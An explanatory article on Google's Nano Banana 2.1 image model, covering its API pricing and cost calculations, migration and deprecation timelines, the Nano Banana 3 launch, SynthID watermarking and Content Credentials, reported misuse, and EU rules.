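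Google calls 2.1 "the more efficient counterpart" to Pro, and at 1K a developer can make four pictures with 2.1 for the price of one from Pro. According to The Decoder, Pro usually makes the nicer picture, but a designer might still prefer to choose from four if the time spent choosing costs less than about ten cents. A paid professional's time costs more than that, so 2.1 makes most sense where software or a customer chooses, or where the first result is usually good enough.

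The price cut also made Nano Banana 2 Lite harder to recommend. At launch, Lite cost half as much as Nano Banana 2 at 1K, but since October it has cost the same as 2.1. Lite still generates an image in the four seconds reported by The Decoder. Blanco suggests comparing the two models for a single picture at 1K. Anyone who needs several reference images or several rounds of editing now has no financial reason to choose Lite.

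### What 10,000 images cost

At list prices, 10,000 images from Nano Banana 2.1 cost $336 at 1K, $504 at 2K and $756 at 4K. The same number would cost $670, $1,010 and $1,510 with Nano Banana 2. With Pro, they would cost $1,340 at 1K or 2K and $2,400 at 4K.

These sums cover only the finished pictures. Google also charges for what the model reads and for its thinking. *Nano Banana 2.1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price comparison site ModelIndex, lists $1.50 per million input tokens, $7.50 per million output tokens and $0.014 per web search. The output rate must be for text, since 1,120 tokens at $7.50 per million would make a 1K image cost less than a cent. If thinking costs the same as other text, as it does for the language models on Google's price page, the full cost of a request in dollars is

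$$C=\frac{30\,n_{\text{image}}+7.5\,n_{\text{text}}+1.5\,n_{\text{input}}}{10^6}+0.014\,s,$$

where each $n$ is a number of tokens and $s$ is the number of searches that Google charges for.

Suppose an online furniture shop wants 10,000 pictures at 1K resolution, each combining a product photo with a room photo. Assume the model uses 1,000 thinking tokens per picture (a made-up figure) and each input image takes 1,120 tokens, as in Nano Banana 2.

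| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pictures | 11.2 million | $336.00 |
| Thinking | 10 million | $75.00 |
| Input photographs | 22.4 million | $33.60 |
| Total | 43.6 million | $444.60 |

The written prompts would add only a dollar or two. The total is about a third more than the headline price, and redoing one picture in five would add another fifth or more.

A full set of 14 reference images costs about 2.4 cents, which raises the price of a 1K picture by 70 per cent.

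Version 2.1 uses more thinking by default, which could reduce the saving. A finished 1K picture costs 3.36 cents less than before, enough to pay for about 4,500 extra thinking tokens, so a request would cost more overall only if it involved a very long plan. If a developer's bill fell by 40 per cent instead of 50, extra thinking would be a likely explanation.

Google takes 50 per cent off batch requests, which it processes when it has capacity rather than straight away. A shop that can wait may get this discount, which would cut the cost of the furniture pictures to about $222.

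Search can cost more than the pictures. On its price page, Google allows 5,000 free search requests a month, shared across all models from Gemini 3 onwards, and then charges $14 per thousand, the same rate that ModelIndex lists for 2.1. Google charges for each query, and a single picture can take several. With one query per picture, 10,000 pictures would add $70. With three, the bill would be

$$(30{,}000-5{,}000)\times\$0.014=\$350,$$

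slightly more than the pictures themselves. For its newest language models, Google also caps searches at 1,500 a day. If that cap covers image models, even one search per picture would spread the job over a week. The furniture shop should leave Search off.

### Moving from Nano Banana 2

Many developers can move to 2.1 by changing one line of code, replacing the model name `gemini-3.1-flash-image` with `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`. Apps that set the thinking level themselves should work much as before, since 2.1 still has both of the older model's levels. Apps that request drafts of 512 by 512 pixels have to switch to 1K.

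Long inputs may also need checking, because ModelIndex lists a limit of 65,536 tokens for 2.1, half of what Google's service accepted for Nano Banana 2. That would still be several times what 14 reference images need, but it would reduce the maximum video length from about 25 minutes to about 12. The listed limit may be wrong, since the listing dates from the day after release and omits video as an input, which Google's own guide includes.

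Some developers had only recently switched from Imagen. In its guide for apps that used Imagen, Firebase recommended replacing the fast version of Imagen 4 with Nano Banana 2 on minimal thinking, the standard version with Nano Banana 2 on high thinking, and the Ultra version with Pro. A developer who switched just before Google's August deadline had only seven weeks before Google deprecated the new model too.

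### Did Google shut down Nano Banana 2?

According to Blanco, Google said only that it would not shut down Nano Banana 2 in the API before 29 October, 23 days after the deprecation notice. OpenAI gave developers longer notice, about six months, for its image model GPT-Image 1.5. It announced on 2 June that the model would shut down on 1 December, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates compiled from the companies' pages.

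Nano Banana 2 probably remained available after 29 October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Google's developer notes, has no entry from 27 October to 3 December about the model's shutdown. In that period, Google announced that it would redirect requests for five other models to newer ones, and gave a date for each. It would be odd for Google to shut down a widely used image model without similar notice.

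Google has also let earliest shutdown dates pass before. Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates This Fall* (2026) warned that Gemini 2.5 could shut down as early as 16 October. But Google didn't deprecate Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash until 2 November, and it started redirecting their requests on 1 December, more than six weeks after the earliest date.

The Japanese list is less helpful here because it gives only future shutdown dates. On 29 November it did not include Nano Banana 2 among the shutdowns due by 10 February 2027, but a model that had already closed would also be missing.

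When Google retires Nano Banana 2, it may redirect requests to the successor, as it did with those five models. Developers who had not switched models would then get 2.1, probably at the lower price, and might not notice until a customer complained that the pictures looked different. Requests for 512-pixel images could fail.

Shutdown dates can differ between the developers' API and Google Cloud. Digital Matters gave 2 October as the shutdown date for the original Nano Banana in the API, while Google Cloud planned to keep it until March 2027.

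### Nano Banana 3

Google released Nano Banana 3 on 8 December. *Nano Banana 3 In Google Search, AI Mode & Google Lens* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google called the model its best yet and said it "directly addresses top user feedback from the past year". Much of that feedback was evidently about control, because most of the new features help people change one part of a picture without changing the rest.

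Users can now select an object directly. GadgetBond's *Google expands Nano Banana 3 to its Pics app* (2026) shows an example in which the user has selected a bowl of matcha in an illustration. "Remove" and "Replace" buttons appear beside it, and the user has typed "a matcha whisk" and only has to press "Apply". With 2.1, the user could have marked the area or described the bowl in words, but selecting the object is less ambiguous, especially when the image contains several bowls.

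Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Launches Nano Banana 3 With Layer-Based Image Editing* that the model can also split a flat picture into layers, which are separate images stacked like drawings on sheets of clear plastic. Designers have used layers for decades because they can move or recolour one without changing the others. If the lamp in the lighting shop's advertisement had its own layer, the owner could slide it to the right without altering Ana's and Ben's faces.

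Separating a finished photograph into layers is much harder than building a picture from layers. A photograph of a lamp in front of a wall doesn't show the wallpaper behind the lamp, so the model has to generate it. The model also has to assign the lamp's shadow to either the lamp or the floor. If the shadow stays on the floor when the lamp moves, the picture will look wrong. A user who only wants to change the lamp's colour can ignore these problems, since the lamp still covers the generated wallpaper.

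Layers depend on transparency, which Google's new model also offers for whole images, the headline feature in Bonifacic's *Google's Nano Banana 3 can generate transparent images* (2026). Besides red, green and blue values, a transparent image stores a fourth number for each pixel that records how solid it is, from 1 in the middle of a logo to 0 in the empty area around it, with values in between for soft edges, hair or glass. When a designer places the image over a background, software uses this number to blend the two, just as it uses a painted mask to blend an edit into a photograph. Without it, a shop that wants the same lamp on ten different backgrounds has to cut the lamp out of each picture with another tool. JPEG files can't store transparency, but Nano Banana 3 produces transparent PNG files in Flow, according to GadgetBond's *Google Flow adds Nano Banana 3 with 8K upscaling and layer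 editing* (2026).

Flow also gained 8K upscaling, which enlarges a picture after the model has made it. If Google uses "8K" as it uses "4K", a square picture would be 8,192 pixels on each side, twice the width of a 4K one. Printed at 300 dots per inch, it would be about 69 centimetres wide, enough for a large poster.

Google redesigned image-making in the Gemini app at the same time. People can now generate up to ten images at once and have finer control over colours and fonts, according to Keverenge. They can also save and share a visual style. Trono and Manzari (2026) promoted this feature as "style packs" in *Introducing Nano Banana 3 and a fresh new image experience in Gemini*. A teacher could use a style pack to give a year's worth of posters the same look.

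In October The Decoder expected the next big improvement in image quality to come from Gemini 4 Argon, a Pro model Google had announced. By 1 December Google was already phasing out Argon in favour of Gemini 4 Carbon. Nano Banana 3 came out a week later, sooner than some people had expected and not through Argon.

### What happened to version 2.1

Google replaced 2.1 completely in Search, telling Schwartz that Nano Banana 3 would handle every request to create or edit an image there, worldwide and without a subscription. If AI Overviews never used 2.1, they moved directly to Nano Banana 3. Google also began giving the new model to everyone in the Gemini app and to users of its coding tool Antigravity and the research tool Gemini Notebook. In Google Pics, 2.1 had been the newest model for only 22 days.

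In the API, by contrast, an app keeps using the model named in its code until the developer changes the name or Google withdraws the model. Google had not deprecated 2.1 in the API by 3 December, and the Japanese list showed no shutdown date for it up to 10 February 2027. Just before Nano Banana 3's release, Google still recommended 2.1 as the replacement for Nano Banana 2.

Its successor was clearly coming to developers. Hours before the launch, EconoTimes' *Nano Banana 3 Identifier Appears in Google Cloud Listings* reported that what looked like the new model's name had appeared on Google's pages for API usage limits, under the free, paid, priority and batch categories. No price was public yet, so developers couldn't tell whether the new features would cost more than 3.36 cents a picture.

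Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 the day 2.1 came out, and could do the same to 2.1 when its successor arrives. Developers can prepare by keeping the model's name in a single setting and saving a few dozen typical requests with good results, to compare with the next model's pictures before switching.

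## How are its images marked, and what limits misuse?

Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to every image from Nano Banana 2.1. It very probably also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of where the file came from. Both help people find out later that AI made or changed an image. To prevent harmful images, Google relies instead on training, filters and rules of use.

### What people did with earlier versions

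The kind of editing that puts Ana and Ben on a sofa could also put a politician in a riot. In December 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Nano Banana Pro for pictures to support 30 false claims, and the model produced one for every claim. The test did not measure how many people would believe the pictures.

Accurate lettering also makes it easier to forge documents. In November 2025 an engineer in Bengaluru used Nano Banana Pro to make Indian identity cards for an invented person, and posted them as a warning. Such a card would fail a check against the government's records, but it could fool a hotel clerk who only glances at it.

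WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures without their consent. Google replied that its policies prohibit using its tools for sexually explicit content. That rule may not cover bikini pictures, which can degrade a woman who never agreed to them even if they aren't explicit. The Gemini app offered both the original Nano Banana and Pro at the time, so either could have made the Gemini pictures.

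All three cases predate 2.1. But a model that keeps faces more consistent, spells better and makes fewer unintended changes is also more useful to forgers, so the same safeguards would have more misuse to prevent.

### How SynthID marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system as a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After the image model finishes a picture, the encoder changes its pixels very slightly to add the mark. The decoder can later examine a picture and score how likely it is to contain the mark. A score above a set threshold counts as a detection. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

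Other watermarks are added during generation, some with no loss of picture quality. Google chose to add its mark afterwards so that one detector could cover all its present and future image models. This is a sensible choice for a company that released five Nano Banana models between August 2025 and October 2026, but it slightly changes every picture it marks.

Training has to make the mark hard to see and easy to detect. In each round, the encoder marks a picture $x$ to give $f(x)$, and the computer then applies a random everyday change $\tau$, such as a crop or a colour filter. The decoder $g$ should answer $+1$ for the marked picture and $-1$ for an unmarked one. The goal is

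$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $d$ measures the visible difference between the two pictures and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a tougher mark that people are more likely to notice.

The mark can also contain a short code, which lets Google distinguish between models or customers. Reading a code is harder than giving a yes or no. In tests with everyday changes, the decoder got 99.59 per cent of the individual bits right. If errors were independent, it would read a 100-bit code perfectly only about 66 per cent of the time:

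$$0.9959^{100}\approx 0.66.$$

(The 100 bits are for illustration. In practice, errors probably cluster in the most heavily altered pictures, and a system can add extra bits to correct them.) Gowal and colleagues therefore treat detecting and reading the code as separate problems.

### Can people see it?

Google's developers tested early versions of the watermark by putting marked and unmarked copies of images side by side and trying to tell which was which. They wanted to be right 40 to 60 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test was strict because they could zoom in and knew what their marks tended to look like.

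In a more realistic test, outside raters viewed one picture at a time and reported any flaws. Each watermarking method got 10,000 ratings on 1,000 Imagen pictures, half for marked copies and half for unmarked ones. SynthID added the fewest visible flaws of the methods tested. Two rival methods scored well on automatic measures of picture quality but poorly with the raters, so those measures were a poor guide to visible flaws.

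Some pictures have few places to hide a mark, so it may be easier to see or easier to lose. Gowal and colleagues mention black-and-white photographs, logos in a few flat colours, slow gradients and sparse drawings. The volcano poster could be another example if it has large areas of plain colour, and so could a forged receipt, which is mostly white paper.

### Does it survive cropping, compression and resizing?

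In Google's published test, the detector nearly always found the mark. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes in six groups. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000, averaged over the harshest versions of the changes. The table gives the share of marked pictures that the detector found.

| Type of change | Random strength | Harshest strength |
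|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Overlays | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All changes | 99.98% | 99.72% |

Compression presumably belongs to the quality group, and cropping to the spatial one. The detector worked on pictures resized to 512 by 512 pixels, so all the results include some resizing. When the edits were applied at random strength, it missed about two marked pictures in 10,000. Only the harshest combinations of edits caused real difficulty, with about one miss in 50.

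WAM, the best rival overall, detected 90.62 per cent of marks at random strength and 83.37 per cent at the harshest. StegaStamp, an older method, survived noise and loss of quality perfectly, but the detector found only about a quarter of its marks after spatial changes. Its marks were also the most visible.

These results are good, but Google was testing its own product. It also tested SynthID-O, the version it supplies to partners, which may differ from the one it uses on Nano Banana images. All the test pictures were photographs, which Google chose because realistic pictures are the most likely source of misinformation, so the test is less informative about receipts, identity cards and diagrams.

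A person who sets out to remove the mark may succeed, and Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible.

### What a positive result proves

A positive result is strong evidence that a picture passed through an AI tool that uses SynthID. How strong depends partly on how common marked pictures are among those checked. If $p$ is the share of pictures that carry the mark, $T$ the share of marked pictures that the detector finds and $F$ the share of unmarked ones that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged picture really is marked is

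$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

With the test's figures, $T=0.9998$ and $F=0.001$, the chance that a flagged picture is really marked is 99 per cent if one picture in ten is marked, 91 per cent if one in 100 is, and 50 per cent if one in 1,000 is. A website that scanned millions of old family photographs would therefore need a stricter threshold than a journalist checking one suspicious picture. Google can set the threshold to suit the use, and its public tools may well have a lower rate of false alarms than the test did.

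The result also doesn't mean AI invented the whole scene. If the owner of the living room only swaps her blue sofa for a brown one, the new picture gets the mark even though the room is real. A yes or no doesn't show which part changed, so a newspaper that found the mark on a photograph of a protest would still have to find out whether someone had added the crowd or just brightened the sky.

The mark also doesn't prove that the image came from a Google tool. OpenAI has begun adding SynthID to its images through a partnership with Google, and Search Engine Journal reports that several companies are adopting it. The code inside the mark could distinguish between companies, if the checking tool reads it and shows the result. Wider adoption makes a positive result less specific but the system much more useful, because most people care more about whether a picture is real than about which company's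 model made it.

### What a negative result proves

A negative result from the SynthID detector proves very little. The picture may be a real photograph, or it may come from one of the many image models that don't use SynthID. Less often, someone has altered a marked picture so heavily that the detector misses the watermark.

When a user uploads a picture to the Gemini app and asks whether AI made it, Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). The wording of the answer matters because a watermark check is a measurement with a known error rate, while a judgment based on odd-looking hands is an opinion that will become less reliable as image models improve.

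In May 2026 Google added the check to Search, where people can use it through Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search, and planned to bring it to Chrome within weeks. Google had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). Having the check in Search matters because few people will open a separate website to check an image before they share it.

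### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are data attached to a file, listing which tool made it and what edits followed. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Google compares their protection to the digital signatures that secure online payments.

A signature of this kind works in three steps. Software first reduces the picture and its record $m$ to a short fingerprint $H(m)$, which changes completely if even one pixel changes. Google then signs the fingerprint with a secret key:

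$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}\big(H(m)\big).$$

Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and use Google's public key to check that it matches the signature $s$. Without the secret key, a forger can't produce a valid signature for a different picture.

Google Cloud says that the signer for images from its Gemini models is Google LLC and that the tool appears as "Google Media Processing Services". People can inspect this record on the Content Credentials website.

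A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the last signed step and that the record comes from the named signer. Whether the record is true still depends on the signer's honesty. An AI-made picture with a correct record counts as authentic, because the standard doesn't sort pictures into real and fake. This may surprise someone who sees only the word "authentic" beside the picture.

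If the signature is invalid, someone has changed the file with software that doesn't support the standard. That person may have been a forger, or a teacher cropping a poster. If there are no credentials, the viewer learns nothing, because most pictures have never had any.

### Why use both?

Content Credentials can hold a detailed history of an image, but they are stored alongside the picture in the file, and software often discards them by accident. SynthID holds much less information, but it is embedded in the pixels, so it stays with the image when the credentials are lost.

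| What happens to an image from 2.1 | SynthID | Content Credentials, if attached |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Detectable | Valid |
| Someone edits it in software that supports the standard | Usually detectable | Valid, with the edit added |
| Someone crops it in other software | Usually detectable | Invalid or missing |
| A website compresses it and drops the attached data | Usually detectable | Missing |

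Credentials can also authenticate real photographs. Some cameras and phones sign pictures as they take them, so a news agency can show that its file came from a camera. SynthID can't do this, because a watermark for AI images can only show that a picture is not purely a photograph.

Google states in its developer guide that all generated images include SynthID, so it certainly applies to version 2.1. The evidence for Content Credentials is less direct. Google began attaching them to Nano Banana Pro images in November 2025, in the Gemini app, Google Ads and its cloud service. By July 2026, Google Cloud listed every Nano Banana model then available as supporting them. That list is older than 2.1, and the developer guide mentions only SynthID. Google probably hasn't dropped the credentials from a new model while expanding them elsewhere, but a developer who needs them can inspect a sample file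 to confirm.

### The visible mark became optional

Images from the Gemini app also had a visible mark, which Google has let users switch off since 14 August 2026. Digital Pakistan reports that the setting covered the Nano Banana models in Gemini and Flow, with Search to follow, and that SynthID and Content Credentials stay in place. So when 2.1 arrived in October, users could make images marked as AI only in ways that viewers have to check for.

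Designers had good reason to want the visible mark removed, since a logo in the corner spoils an advertisement. Its removal also makes little difference to determined liars, who could already erase it easily with other software. But many misleading pictures start as jokes or illustrations and spread among people who never knew their origin. The visible mark helped in those cases, while the invisible ones help only if somebody checks for them or if websites check automatically and show a label.

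Weatherbed, in *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, asks whether the two systems can make a difference against deepfakes now that they have the chance. Her example is the picture of Pope Francis in a stylish white coat that fooled many people in 2023. Someone made it with Midjourney, so a mark that only Google used would not have helped. Gowal and colleagues at Google write that SynthID alone won't solve misinformation or impersonation, and that all the major companies need to mark their images and show the results to the public. OpenAI's adoption of SynthID is the best sign so far that this could happen, but it doesn't address open models that people run on their own computers, where users can skip the marking step.

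### Google's other safeguards

Google's fullest public account of its safety work on these image models covers Nano Banana 2, and 2.1 probably went through much the same process. The work begins with the training data, which Google DeepMind says it filters and labels extensively to reduce harmful content. This helps most with material that a model could hardly draw without seeing examples. It helps less with edits that put someone in a bikini, because a model can learn about faces and swimwear from innocent pictures.

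Further training then teaches the model how to respond to requests, using written examples and feedback from people and other models. Google also puts safety filters in its products, separate from the model. The model may therefore refuse a request for a sexual picture of a real person, or a filter may block it, and someone who gets past one can still be stopped by the other.

Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent:

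- sexual abuse and exploitation of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

The list doesn't include deception. A fake receipt, or a false news picture that is neither hateful nor sexual, such as a senator shaking hands with a criminal, doesn't clearly fall under any of the six. Google deals with deception in its rules for users instead, telling developers not to make images that "deceive, harass, or harm" and to upload only pictures they have the rights to. This could explain why Nano Banana Pro so readily illustrated the false claims NewsGuard gave it, because a rule for users, unlike a refusal, depends on Google finding out after the picture has been made.

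A reasonable argument for this is that the model can't distinguish a forged receipt from a film prop, or a false news picture from satire, because the pictures may be identical and differ only in use. Refusing them all would frustrate many honest users. The argument is weaker for identity cards, which have few honest uses and could easily be generated with the word "specimen" on them.

Google used automated tests and human raters to check Nano Banana 2 throughout its training. Before release, specialist teams tried to make the model break the policies (red teaming), evaluators from outside the development team made their own assessment, and there was a separate ethics and safety review. The content checks also covered child safety and how the model represents different groups of people.

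The model card gives no failure rates for any of these measures. It reports how much people liked the model's pictures, but not how often the red team got it to produce a forbidden one. Its only specific safety finding is reassuring about severe risks but has almost no bearing on fake photographs. Google DeepMind judged the image model unlikely to reach any of the dangerous-capability thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, had not reached them.

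Nano Banana 2.1 isn't allowed to use photographs of real people from the web when it uses Search. This makes it slightly harder to fake a picture of someone whose appearance the model hasn't already learned, but the user can upload a photograph instead.

### The law in the European Union

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in July. Nano Banana 2.1 is a general image editor, but a developer who used it to build a nudification app would probably break the law as well as Google's rules.

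The AI Act also requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. SynthID and Content Credentials are both marks of this kind. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 offered extra time only for systems on the market by 2 August 2026. If the final amendment kept this condition, the requirement applied to 2.1 from its release in October, while Google had longer to comply for Nano Banana 2 and Pro.
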